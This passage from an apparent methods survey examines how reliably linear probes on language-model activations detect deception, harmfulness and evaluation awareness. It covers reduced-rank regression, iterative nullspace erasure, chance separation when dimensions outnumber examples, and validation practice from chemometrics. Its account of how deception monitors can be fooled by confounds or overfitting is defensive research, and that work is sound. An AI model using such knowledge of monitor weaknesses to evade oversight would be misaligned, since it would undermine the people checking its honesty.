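The closest recent demonstration of RRR on language model activations comes from neuroscience. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) investigated which part of a model's activations predicts brain activity in people who hear the same words. Instead of labels, they used recordings from hundreds of electrodes or many thousands of brain-scan voxels, collected while people listened to a podcast or stories or watched a film. They took activations from five layers of each of five language models, including Llama 3 8B, and of a randomly initialised GPT-2.

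For each rank r, they fitted ridge regression, took the SVD of the fitted responses and projected the activations onto the resulting r directions. They then trained a new ridge model on the projections and measured how well its predictions correlated with held-out brain activity. For comparison, they did the same with the first r principal components of the activations.

RRR predicted as well as the full activations with 1–3% of the dimensions. For the podcast, it needed 20 directions on average, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Low-rank RRR models often predicted better than the full activations, but PCA brought no such improvement. An RRR subspace with tens of dimensions, found using other participants' data, also worked for a new participant. RRR subspaces transferred less well between datasets, but still better than PCA subspaces.

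These small ranks don't prove that brains and language models share only a few dimensions. Paris and Finn acknowledge that the recordings may contain too little signal to reveal more. The ranks also depend on how they are defined. Paris and Finn looked for the lowest rank at which the 10th to 90th percentiles of recording sites all reached 99% of their best performance, ignoring percentiles whose best correlation was 0.005 or less. Lowering that correlation cut-off to zero raised the rank by about 1,000 for some model layers.

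They also found that speech volume was easier to predict from the RRR subspace than from a PCA subspace of the same size, even though the models had processed only a transcript. The RRR subspace probably contains features of language that correlate with loud speech. RRR could have the same problem with deception labels, since it keeps any direction that helps to predict them.

### Harm categories and the missing safety studies

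RRR appears not to have been used on activations labelled for kinds of deception or harm. *SLIM-LLMs* (Khalid, Srivastava and Srinivasan, 2025) used ridge RRR to predict sensory words and found that 24 dimensions could replace 74 features, but those features were the proportions of words in various categories, not activations. The potential gain is also smaller for safety labels than for brain recordings, because the rank can't exceed the number of labels. With three kinds of lie, RRR can at best reduce three directions to one.

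Harmfulness can be split into more labels. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 harm categories, such as employment scams and racial hate, on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used the shortcut described earlier, stacking the 55 weight vectors and taking the SVD. In every layer but one, the first direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the weights. They conclude that harmfulness occupies a subspace of very low rank.

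The design favours that result. Shah and colleagues contrasted ten harmful prompts per category with ten harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. If all the probes used the same harmless prompts, their weights would have something in common even if the harms did not. Suppose the average activations of the 55 categories and of the harmless prompts are 56 perpendicular vectors of equal length. If we subtract the harmless average from each category average, a single direction accounts for 56/110, or 51%, of the total squared length of the 55 differences. The observed 95% is much higher, so the categories probably share something, but it could be harmfulness or just the style of the dataset that the harmful prompts came from. On other datasets, the probes' average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Repeating the analysis with 55 harmless topics would show how much of the shared direction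 is due to harm.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what was left. The second probes were still accurate, which they took as a sign that the individual categories have a more complex structure. However, a second probe can succeed even when the concept is one-dimensional, because removing the first probe's direction (a filter) doesn't remove the concept's pattern from the activations.

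### Counting directions by erasing them

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, projects its weight vector out of the activations, and repeats both steps on what remains until the classifiers perform no better than chance. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP to remove protected attributes such as gender, and proved that each new classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones. INLP finds directions one at a time for a single label, whereas RRR looks for directions that several labels share.

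In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used INLP to count deception directions. They had six models (from the Qwen 2.5 family and its DeepSeek reasoning variants) write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained logistic probes on the last token's activation to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Probe accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds of INLP in Qwen 3B, but only after nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. Boxo and colleagues conclude that the models encode deception in many linear directions, and they expect to find more in more capable models.

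The number of directions INLP removes doesn't measure the dimension of a concept. Erasing the difference in means removes the linear information about a yes-or-no label in one projection, but INLP usually needs more because it removes the classifier's weight vector. In the neuroimaging example, the classifier learns the weights (1, −1) to cancel the heartbeat in channel 1. Projecting them out leaves the direction (1, 1), where the score is the signal plus twice the heartbeat. A second classifier can still find the signal there, so INLP removes two directions for a one-dimensional signal.

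Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. With unlimited data, the count in this example is one if channel 1 contains no heartbeat and two if it contains any, even though the two versions hold the same information, since each is an invertible mixture of the other. In a larger example, the labels depended on two dimensions out of eight. The count was two in the original coordinates but eight, the maximum possible, in all 200 stretched and mixed versions that Jin and colleagues tried. When they measured distances with the data's own covariance, the count was two every time. The rank of an unpenalised RRR fit doesn't change under such mixing either, because the fitted labels stay the same.

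Estimation error further increases the number of rounds INLP needs. Jin and colleagues simulated 1,024-dimensional data in which only the first coordinate determined the label. They estimated the difference in means from 100 examples, projected it out and trained a new classifier on fresh data. The new classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.881. The direction estimated from 100 examples has an expected cosine of only about 0.24 with the true one, so projecting it out leaves most of the concept in place. With 8,000 examples, the AUROC after projection fell to 0.572. Real deception datasets often have a few hundred examples and several thousand dimensions, so INLP would probably need many rounds even if deception had a single direction.

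The increase with model size is equally ambiguous. Larger models have more dimensions, and Boxo and colleagues' probes started from a higher accuracy in them, so INLP had more to remove. Overfitting can also inflate the count if accuracy is measured on the training examples. A run with shuffled labels would measure this effect, but the main text doesn't report one.

The count is still a practical measure of redundancy. If a label remains readable after 50 projections, erasing one probe's direction won't prevent a new probe from detecting it. But the extra directions don't necessarily improve detection. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, an INLP-based probe had an average AUROC of 0.47 across four test sets and two layers, the same as ordinary logistic regression.

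The extra projections also do harm. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the difference in means removed linear separability and disturbed the rest of the space less than INLP's repeated projections. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that INLP, mean projection and LEACE all greatly reduced a probe's accuracy on grammatical properties in BERT, but INLP altered the model much more than the other two.

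Other counts of deception directions measure different things. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that 8 to 15 principal components were enough for a probe to carry over to new datasets, but a logistic probe on 15 components still uses a single direction to detect deception. To interpret an INLP count, researchers could add one fixed vector to half of a set of honest activations and count the rounds INLP needs to erase the difference. If this one-dimensional concept also took dozens of rounds, the counts for deception would be weak evidence that deception has many dimensions.

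## Chance separation when dimensions outnumber examples

The exact fit that undermines reduced-rank regression is a problem for linear methods in general. If someone relabelled Bajwa and Poesio's training replies by coin toss, a linear classifier could still separate the two groups perfectly, but the direction it found would be useless on new replies. A direction that perfectly separates the real labels can also fail on new replies, and how badly depends on the method, the number of examples and how variance is distributed across the activation space.

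### Counting separable labellings

A direction w whose scores equal the labels must satisfy n equations, wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ, in p unknowns. When p is at least n and the activation vectors are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for every choice of labels, so some direction always separates the classes perfectly.

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out what happens with more examples than dimensions. The result assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any p or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(n, p) be the number of ways to label n points so that a hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes, and add one more point. If some separating hyperplane for an old labelling passes through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new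 ones. Otherwise it yields one. Labellings of the first kind number C(n, p − 1), as Orhan (2014) explains in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, because forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension. This gives

C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1)

and, after repeated substitution,

C(n, p) = 2 × the sum of (n − 1 choose k) for k = 0, …, p − 1

The n examples can be labelled in 2ⁿ ways. When n ≤ p, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so all labellings are separable. When n = 2p, exactly half are separable. An adjustable cut-off counts as one extra dimension, so a line in the plane can separate three points in all 8 ways, but it can separate the corners of a square in only 14 of 16 ways. The other two labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other.

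In high dimensions, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate drops sharply from nearly all to almost none as the number of examples grows. With p = 4,096 and a cut-off, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of 4,097 examples and 98% of the labellings of 8,000, but only 1% of the labellings of 8,400. Many safety datasets are far smaller, so zero training error is no evidence that a model represents the concept.

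Perfect training separation is also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets, including one on hate speech, at 28 layers each, and found a linear classifier with no training errors for 152 of the 168 dataset-layer pairs. The labels were real, so the separation could reflect a good representation rather than chance, and the training score can't show which.

### Data piling

Solving the n equations exactly gives every deceptive training example a score of 1 and every honest one a score of 0. Statisticians call this data piling, because the training examples in each class pile up at a single point. Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021), in *Double data piling leads to perfect classification*, note that it occurs whenever p exceeds n − 2. The training examples' deviations from their class means span at most n − 2 dimensions, and any direction perpendicular to all of them gives every training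 example in a class the same score.

Infinitely many directions pile the training data into one point per class. In *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, Ahn and Marron (2010) studied the direction that puts the two points furthest apart. It is the γ = 0 end of Jung's scale and also the shortest solution to least squares. The training data have no within-class variance along it, so the separation is infinite by LDA's criterion. New examples don't project onto the two points, so Chang and colleagues regard piling as a possible sign of overfitting.

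### Random labels in 4,096 dimensions

Difference in means can also show a separation that is due to chance, even though it isn't fitted to reproduce the labels. Suppose there are 100 examples per class, the 4,096 coordinates are independent with variance 1, and the labels are random. Each class average then has variance 0.01 in every coordinate, so each entry of the measured Δμ has variance 0.02. The squared length of Δμ is about 4,096 × 0.02 = 82, so its length is about 9, although the true difference is zero.

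Along this direction, the training examples have a standard deviation of about 1 around their class averages. The class averages are nine standard deviations apart, so the training AUROC is within one billionth of 1. The AUROC on new examples is 0.5. PLS with one component uses the same direction, and its scores explain about 95% of the variance in the random training labels.

Now suppose the classes really differ, by 3 standard deviations along one direction. Someone who knew that direction would get an AUROC of 0.98. The measured Δμ is the sum of the true difference, with squared length 9, and noise, with squared length 82. With unit variances, Jung's result on the angle between estimated and true directions becomes

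cosine = ‖Δμ‖ / √(‖Δμ‖² + p/n₁ + p/n₀)

where Δμ is the true difference and n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes. Here it gives 3/√91 ≈ 0.31. New examples of the two classes are therefore only 0.94 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, and the held-out AUROC is about 0.75. The measured length has hardly changed, from 9.1 with random labels to 9.5 with a real difference, and the training data look perfectly separated in both cases.

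Even when each entry of a class average is quite accurate, the errors added over thousands of entries can outweigh the signal. Fan and Fan (2008) call this noise accumulation in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*.

At a cosine of 0.31, only a tenth of the estimated direction's squared length lies along the concept's direction, so steering with it would mostly add noise. The cosine would still look impressive in a comparison of directions, because it is about twenty times what two unrelated directions would typically have.

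Adding more examples helps slowly. About 900 per class would raise the cosine to 0.71 and the AUROC to 0.93. Matched pairs need far fewer examples. If the members of a pair share 90% of their within-class variance in every direction, 100 pairs reach a cosine of 0.72.

### Effective dimensionality

Real activations vary a lot along some axes and hardly at all along most others. Suppose the activations still have 4,096 coordinates, but all the variance lies in 100 equally noisy dimensions. Random labels then give a Δμ with squared length 100 × 0.02 = 2, so the classes are 1.41 standard deviations apart in the training data and the training AUROC is only about 0.84. With a real gap of 3 inside those dimensions, the cosine rises to 0.90 and the held-out AUROC to 0.97.

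For unequal variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal axes, the effective dimensionality for this purpose is

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

and, unless a handful of axes dominate, the difference in means has a training AUROC on random labels of about Φ(√(D/m)), where m is the number of examples per class. The noise in Δμ along an axis is proportional to the axis's variance, so thousands of quiet axes add little to it. If the variance falls off as 1/j along the j-th axis, 4,096 dimensions have a D of only about 48.

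This protection depends on the method. If the other 3,996 dimensions have a variance of 0.0001 instead of zero, D is still about 100 and the difference in means behaves as before. But the activation vectors are linearly independent again, so unpenalised least squares separates any random labelling perfectly by giving the low-variance dimensions very large weights. Even with exactly 100 dimensions, Cover's formula implies that a hyperplane with a cut-off can separate more than half of the random labellings of 200 examples.

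Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's count to data that lie exactly on low-dimensional sets. The number of separable labellings depends on the dimension of the pieces, not on p, if the pieces are flat, and on how many dimensions they span if they are curved. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but can span the whole space, and a linear classifier can use every dimension it spans. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) estimates intrinsic dimensions of 21 to 34 for a model's hidden states during three kinds of reasoning, but the number of dimensions available to a linear probe may be considerably larger.

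### How each method fails

Least squares and the difference in means go wrong at different sizes. The table keeps 100 examples per class and a true gap of 3, with independent unit-variance dimensions, and gives the approximate AUROC on new examples:

| Dimensions | Difference in means | Unpenalised least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 190 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 800 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

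Least squares is worst when p is close to n. The estimated covariance is then nearly singular, and some axes have almost no variance in the sample by chance. Inverting the covariance gives those axes huge weights. When p is much larger than n, the shortest of the many exact solutions has much smaller weights, and in this example it's nearly as good as the difference in means, even though it piles the training data perfectly. Data piling is therefore a reason to distrust the training score, but it doesn't prove that a direction is bad.

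Huang, Hogg and Villar (*Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions*, 2020) found the same peak in simulated regressions with 64 examples and 32 strong axes. The error of least squares rose sharply near 64 dimensions, while ridge regression and regression on 32 principal components showed no peak. With 128 dimensions, adding examples made least squares worse as the number of examples approached 128. They also prove that when dimensions outnumber examples, one badly chosen training example can make the error of least squares arbitrarily large. The example only has to lie very close to the subspace that the others span, which forces the fit to use a direction with almost no variance. Nearly identical texts with different labels might accidentally cause a similar problem.

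LDA with a pseudo-inverse, which did badly in Jung's simulations, does worse than either column of the table. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) proves that the worst-case error of this version of LDA tends to one half, the rate of random guessing, as p/n grows. The proof uses the case of equal variances. The pseudo-inverse keeps a subspace that captures only about n/p of the squared length of the true difference. In the 4,096-dimensional example this is 5%, and the held-out AUROC is about 0.56.

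Bickel and Levina compare LDA with a rule that ignores all correlations between coordinates, which amounts to standardising the activations and taking the difference in means. The rule's worst-case error stays below one half if log p is small relative to n and the ratio of the correlation matrix's largest to smallest eigenvalue is bounded. Ignoring correlations biases the covariance estimate, but it can still reduce classification error when the unbiased estimate is very noisy.

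The assumptions behind this result and the error added by ignoring correlations limit how far it applies to activations. Bickel and Levina restrict the class means so that later coordinates matter less and less, which makes the means easy to estimate. Fan and Fan drop that restriction and show that the rule can then do no better than guessing, because noise accumulates. In an example in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010), ignoring correlations raises the error from 6.7% to 30.9%, even though the covariance is known. If every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, one eigenvalue grows with p, and Bickel and Levina's bound becomes useless.

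Jung simulated that last case with 50 examples per class, 400 dimensions and correlations of 0.1. When half the coordinates carried signal, a rule that selected features but ignored correlations misclassified 49% of new examples. Pseudo-inverse LDA misclassified 28%, and a direction with γ chosen by cross-validation misclassified 9%. Activations probably resemble this case more than the one with independent coordinates, because they have a few dominant axes. It is better to correct only for the largest axes, which a few hundred examples can estimate.

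Ridge regression and PLS with few components both do roughly this. The ridge penalty works less well when the concept lies along a low-variance axis. In *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 examples per class in 100 dimensions, with the lowest achievable error fixed at 10%. Ridge-penalised LDA did worse when the class difference lay along the lowest-variance axis than when it lay along the highest-variance one, and stretching the lowest-variance axis before fitting improved its performance.

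The number of PLS components is a poor guide to the amount of overfitting. When variance is spread evenly, as in the random-label example, the second component raises the explained share of the label variance from 95% to over 99%, and PLS is almost identical to least squares after two or three components. When a few axes hold most of the variance, PLS approaches least squares more slowly and stopping early has more effect.

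PCA can't fit the labels while choosing its components, because it doesn't use them. Huang and colleagues give a bound on the error of regression on k components that doesn't involve p, provided that the total variance divided by the largest variance is small relative to n and the k-th axis has enough variance. But the bound includes a bias term for any signal outside the k components, and more data doesn't remove it if k stays fixed. The classifier fitted afterwards can also overfit. LDA on 100 components is unreliable with 200 examples, as the first row of the table shows, but with 490 examples, errors in the estimated covariance reduce the gap between class scores by only about a tenth.

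### When more dimensions do no harm

In the worked example, extra dimensions hurt because they contain only noise. If each new coordinate instead separated the classes by the same small amount, doubling p from 4,096 to 8,192 would lengthen the true difference from 3 to 4.24. The cosine would stay at 0.31, so the direction would be no more accurate, but the held-out AUROC for detecting the concept would rise from 0.75 to 0.83.

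In Huang and colleagues' simulations, least squares, ridge regression and regression on principal components had nearly the same error once p was well above 64, and that error kept falling as p grew. The added coordinates shared the same 32 strong axes, so they gave further measurements of the same signals. Huang and colleagues also cite work by Cook and others showing that PLS performs best when many coordinates each carry a little of the signal.

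Chang and colleagues study a model in which the classes differ in almost all coordinates and a few axes have variances that grow with p. They prove that as p goes to infinity with n fixed, only one ridge penalty, a negative one, gives a direction on which new examples also pile on two points, so that classification is perfect. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't justify negative penalties on 4,096-dimensional activations, but it does show that a high p/n doesn't always prevent good classification.

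A model's p is fixed, but researchers can add dimensions by joining activations from several layers, as Luo and colleagues did with 19 layers. Whether this helps depends on how much new evidence about the concept the extra layers add relative to noise.

### Chance fits and confounds

A chance fit is a pattern in the sample that doesn't exist in the population. It shrinks as the sample grows. In *Before the Choice* (2026), sample size limited a control probe trained on 5,376-dimensional activations. The probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 to 421 and then 852 examples.

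A confound, such as a difference in length between deceptive and honest replies, exists in the population too, so more examples of the same kind only measure it more precisely. Suppose that in the 4,096-dimensional example the classes differ by 3 in the concept and also by 3 in a perpendicular confound. The difference in means then has these AUROCs on new examples:

| New examples | 100 training examples per class | 10,000 per class |
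|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Confound absent | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Confound reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The confound raises the score on held-out examples from the same dataset from 0.75 to 0.90, so an ordinary train–test split makes the confounded dataset look better than a clean one. More data brings that score close to 1 but doesn't improve the score on data where the confound is reversed.

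Shuffling the labels reveals chance fits but not confounds, because it breaks the labels' link to a confound as well as to the concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy, which none of 5,000 shuffles matched (p < 0.0002). But differences in task format accounted for all of the separation.

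Random directions are an even weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) projected 100 test prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 real user conversations onto random directions and found AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The paper takes this as evidence that the trained probe's AUROC of 0.7 or more reflects a real distinction between evaluation and deployment. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the two groups, so even a real gap of 3 standard deviations would give it an AUROC of only about 0.51. The control would therefore be near 0.5 whether the probe tracked evaluation, the style of the benchmark or nothing.

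A control for a confound must keep the suspected confound and remove the concept. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used such a control for a probe that separated a model fine-tuned on correct answers from one fine-tuned on incorrect answers, with an AUROC near 1. A second probe, trained to separate two versions fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, reached 0.99 to 1.00. Any two fine-tuned versions may therefore be separable, so the first probe's score is not specific evidence about dishonesty.

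## Validation practice from chemometrics

Chemometricians had few samples and many variables decades before anyone probed a language model. A spectrometer measures each sample at hundreds or thousands of wavelengths, and readings at neighbouring wavelengths are correlated. Samples are expensive because each one may require a patient, a blood draw and laboratory time. PLS handles correlated variables well and became the standard tool, so chemists also had to learn how easily it separates groups that don't differ. Much of what they learned comes from metabolomics, the study of small molecules in blood, urine and other samples, and most of it applies to activations with little change.

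### Plots of training scores

In 2008, metabolomics researchers took spectra with 382 channels from 23 healthy volunteers and divided the volunteers arbitrarily into groups of 11 and 12. They fitted PLS to the group labels and plotted each volunteer's scores on the components. The plot showed two clearly separate groups. Cross-validation gave a very different picture. Its usual statistic in chemometrics is

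Q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the predicted label of example i when the model is fitted without it, and ȳ is the average label. A perfect model has a Q² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has a Q² of about 0. Here Q² was −0.18, so the model predicted new volunteers worse than a constant would have.

Plots of activations projected onto a direction fitted to those same activations have the same fault. Clusters within a class are more believable than separation between classes, because producing them doesn't improve the fit. A plot of held-out scores is safer, but all the scores should be projections onto one fitted direction. Each cross-validation fold has its own direction, so scores from different folds aren't on a common scale. For the same reason, computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results is better than pooling the scores first.

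### Nested cross-validation

The same researchers then measured how much optimistic bias remains when people use cross-validation. They shuffled the volunteers' sex labels 2,000 times and counted errors in three ways. With random labels, an unbiased procedure should misclassify half of the 23 volunteers, or 11.5 on average. Choosing the number of PLS components by cross-validation, then refitting and scoring the model on all the volunteers, gave an average of 1.5 errors. The cross-validation used to choose the number of components gave 10.0, and nested cross-validation gave 11.5.

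The gap between 10.0 and 11.5 came from choosing a single setting. Probe studies usually choose several, so the gap can be larger. For Bajwa and Poesio's 306 facts, each with an honest and a deceptive reply, nested cross-validation would go as follows:

1. Divide the facts into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining facts into five inner folds. For every combination of layer, pooling rule and penalty, fit a direction on four inner folds, score it on the fifth, and average over the five ways of doing this.
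3. Take the best combination and refit it on all the facts outside the outer fold.
4. Score the outer fold once.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five AUROCs.

32 layers, three pooling rules and five penalties give 480 combinations, and the whole procedure takes 12,005 fits. At one second per fit, it takes a little over three hours.

The resulting score measures the selection procedure rather than any one direction, since the outer folds may select different layers. Researchers can get a direction to use by running the inner selection once more on all the data. The nested score is then a slightly pessimistic estimate of that direction's performance, because the outer fits used only 80% of the examples. The metabolomics researchers preferred to keep all the models and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of confidence. Their 1,000 models classified some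 volunteers correctly every time and one woman wrongly almost every time. A monitor could average several detectors in the same way, but steering and interpretation require a single direction.

### What belongs inside the loop

A test example should not influence any step before it is scored. Camacho (2025) argues in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* that test data should be unavailable while someone is building a model, because the future data it will be used on are unavailable then too. Centring, scaling and variable selection therefore belong inside the cross-validation loop, computed from the training folds alone. Operations that use only an example's own values, such as scaling each activation vector to length 1, can be done inside or outside the loop.

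Centring and scaling don't use the labels, so doing them on the full dataset usually does little harm, but selection that uses the labels can greatly inflate the measured performance. Suppose there are 100 examples per class, 4,096 independent coordinates and random labels. If someone keeps the 20 coordinates on which the class means differ most across the whole dataset, then cross-validates a difference in means on those 20, the AUROC is about 0.9. The true value is 0.5, and the estimate is too high because the held-out examples were used to choose the coordinates. Camacho describes this order of operations as a bad practice that is still widespread.

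In work on activations, the choices to count include the layer, the token position, the pooling rule, the regularisation penalty and the number of components, as well as less obvious ones, such as dropping a group of prompts after seeing that the probe does badly on them. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) is unusually frank about how much one such choice mattered. One of the paper's measures is how evenly a layer's activity is spread over its neurons, computed after clipping values above the 99th percentile so that a few extreme neurons don't dominate. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure separated famous athletes from invented ones at layer 22 with an AUROC of 0.94. Clipping at the 95th percentile instead reduced that to 0.51. The best layer still reached at least 0.89 at all four thresholds tried, so the general finding holds, but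 a claim about layer 22 would not. The original threshold was also the most favourable of the four.

### Permutation tests that repeat the selection

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from selection but doesn't show how high a score chance could produce. A permutation test does. It shuffles the labels, repeats the entire analysis including every choice, and records the final score. After B shuffles, the p-value is

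p = (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B)

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. In the urine data, the correct sex labels gave an average of 3.35 errors under nested cross-validation, and none of the 2,000 shuffles gave so few errors.

The test works even if the analysis isn't nested, as long as each shuffled run repeats every choice made in the real one. Brzezinka used it this way on four Polish language models, the Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The inputs were questions of the form "Who is X?" about 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones. A logistic probe at each layer predicted whether the name was famous or invented, and Brzezinka reported the cross-validated AUROC of the best layer. Shuffling the labels and choosing the best layer afresh each time gave an average AUROC of about 0.65, with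 a 95th percentile between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the model. A best-layer AUROC of 0.70 in a study of this size is therefore indistinguishable from chance.

Choosing the layer accounts for only part of that gap, because Brzezinka also reports the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which raises the chance level. For a single score fixed in advance, with 42 examples in each class, this folded AUROC would average 0.55 by chance and have a 95th percentile of about 0.62. The rest of the gap comes mostly from picking the best of dozens of layers, although cross-validated scores also fluctuate somewhat more than this calculation assumes.

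One shuffle isn't enough to show how high a probe can score by chance. In Brzezinka's data a single shuffle gave 0.62 to 0.64, near the average of the chance distribution and well short of its upper end. This made no difference for the athletes, where the probes scored 0.99 or more. It mattered for the harder task of predicting which of the 42 famous athletes the model would describe correctly. On that task single shuffles scored from 0.67 to 0.87 across models and grading thresholds, and several real probes scored below them. The best result with a reasonable number of examples in both classes was 0.93, in the largest model. Brzezinka calls it suggestive, which seems right given that the smaller class had only nine athletes.

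Shuffles should also preserve the structure of the data. If the examples are contrast pairs, each shuffle should swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs. Shuffling labels across all examples often puts both members of a pair in the same class, so what they share no longer cancels between the classes and the shuffled datasets are noisier than the real one. If all replies to a scenario have the same label, each shuffle should exchange labels between whole scenarios.

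A thousand shuffles of the nested procedure above would take 12 million fits, or about 139 days at a second each. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) avoids this by using ridge regression, whose predictions are linear in the labels. The held-out scores can be written as Πy, where y is the vector of labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations, the folds and the penalty. Once Π has been computed for a layer, each shuffle takes a single multiplication. This doesn't work for logistic regression, because its predictions aren't linear in the labels. If the ridge penalty is also tuned, Π has to be computed for every candidate penalty, and the penalty has to be chosen again in every shuffle.

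Resampling only the test examples while keeping the fitted probe saves time, but it leaves out the variation that comes from fitting. In Braun's simulations with no real difference, such a test gave false positives in up to 8.7% of runs at a nominal rate of 5%, compared with 2.0–2.5% for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

### How much the split can change the answer

SIMCA, the software that metabolomics researchers use most for PLS, by default puts every seventh row of the data in the same fold. The folds therefore depend on the order of the rows, which is usually arbitrary. Triba, Le Moyec and colleagues (2014), in *PLS/OPLS models in metabolomics*, tested how much this matters with blood samples from 114 liver cancer patients, half of whom had viral hepatitis. They put the rows in 50,000 random orders and repeated the analysis each time, using a variant of PLS that usually makes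 the same predictions. The two most extreme orders gave:

| | Least favourable order | Most favourable order |
|---|---|---|
| Components chosen | 1 | 10 |
| Q² | −0.09 | 0.42 |
| Cross-validated AUROC | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| p-value reported by the method | 1 | 0.00004 |

These are the extremes of 50,000 attempts, so a typical pair of orders would differ much less. But a researcher who runs only one order can't know where in that range it falls. Much of the spread came from the number of components, which was chosen using the same folds.

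Triba and colleagues got stable results from a second dataset, in which the two groups differed more clearly, until they deliberately degraded the data. When they kept only 16 patients, Q² varied from 0.23 to 0.92. Its range also widened when they multiplied each spectrum by a random factor, and when they mislabelled 10% of the patients. A 10% mislabelling rate is normal for spontaneous deception. In Luikham's check of a language model's grading, human and model labels disagreed on 15–18% of replies.

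Row order is less arbitrary in language model datasets, which can make the problem worse. If honest and deceptive replies alternate, taking every sixth row puts only one class in each fold. The usual remedy is to split at random within each class, repeat this many times and report the spread of the results. The spread measures only sensitivity to the split, not the full uncertainty, because every split reuses the same examples.

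Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, doesn't depend on row order at all. It nevertheless came last when Rodríguez-Pérez, Fernández and Marco (2018), in *Overoptimism in cross-validation when using partial least squares-discriminant analysis for omics data*, compared five schemes. They simulated two classes with identical distributions, so that the true accuracy was 50%. For each scheme they chose the number of PLS components with the highest cross-validated accuracy and reported that same accuracy, as many published studies do. Ranked by the error of the reported accuracy, from smallest to largest, the schemes were:

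1. The bootstrap, which draws training examples with replacement and tests on those it didn't draw.
2. Bootstrapped Latin partitions, which repeat K-fold cross-validation with the class proportions held constant.
3. Repeated random splits.
4. Four-fold cross-validation.
5. Leave-one-out.

With 50 examples, four-fold cross-validation gave average accuracies of up to 67% for independent variables and 70% for strongly correlated ones. The bootstrap overestimated accuracy by at most three points on average. With 18 examples, some four-fold runs gave accuracies above 90%. The validation methods ranked in the same order on gene measurements from breast cancer patients, and the models selected by leave-one-out also did worst on patients from the same dataset held out for testing.

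Selection favors candidates that scored well by chance, so it inflates an estimate less when that estimate varies less. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues averaged the top three schemes over 20 to 100 splits but ran four-fold cross-validation only once, so their ranking partly reflects the amount of repetition. Their simulated data also had at most 100 variables, and the bias was worst when the number of variables was close to the number of training examples. Activations normally have far more variables than training examples, and the bias was smaller in that range. Nesting is still necessary with the bootstrap because it keeps the data used to choose a candidate separate from the data used to score it, whichever scheme does the splitting.

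Leave-one-out can also give misleadingly low accuracy on balanced data. Removing one deceptive example leaves a majority of honest ones, and vice versa, so a classifier that always predicts the majority class in its training data gets every held-out example wrong and scores 0%. A heavily penalised probe with an intercept behaves similarly.

### Which statistic to use

Q² compares predicted labels with the numbers 0 and 1, although these are only names for the classes. If the true label is 1, Q² penalises a prediction of 2 as heavily as a prediction of 0, even though 2 is firmly on the correct side of the decision threshold. AUROC and the number of misclassifications don't have this problem.

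Another group of metabolomics researchers tested whether the choice of statistic matters by adding known effects to real data. They took lipid measurements from 96 healthy people and altered those of half the people by amounts seen after a change in diet. They then shrank these changes until a permutation test no longer found a difference. The test detected changes of 55% of the original size with AUROC or the number of misclassifications, but only full-size changes with Q². When they instead added a pesticide's signal to spectra, detection with Q² required twice the concentration. They used each statistic both to choose the number of components and to judge the result, and Q² led to simpler models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two uses. Still, the result favours AUROC, which probe researchers already use.

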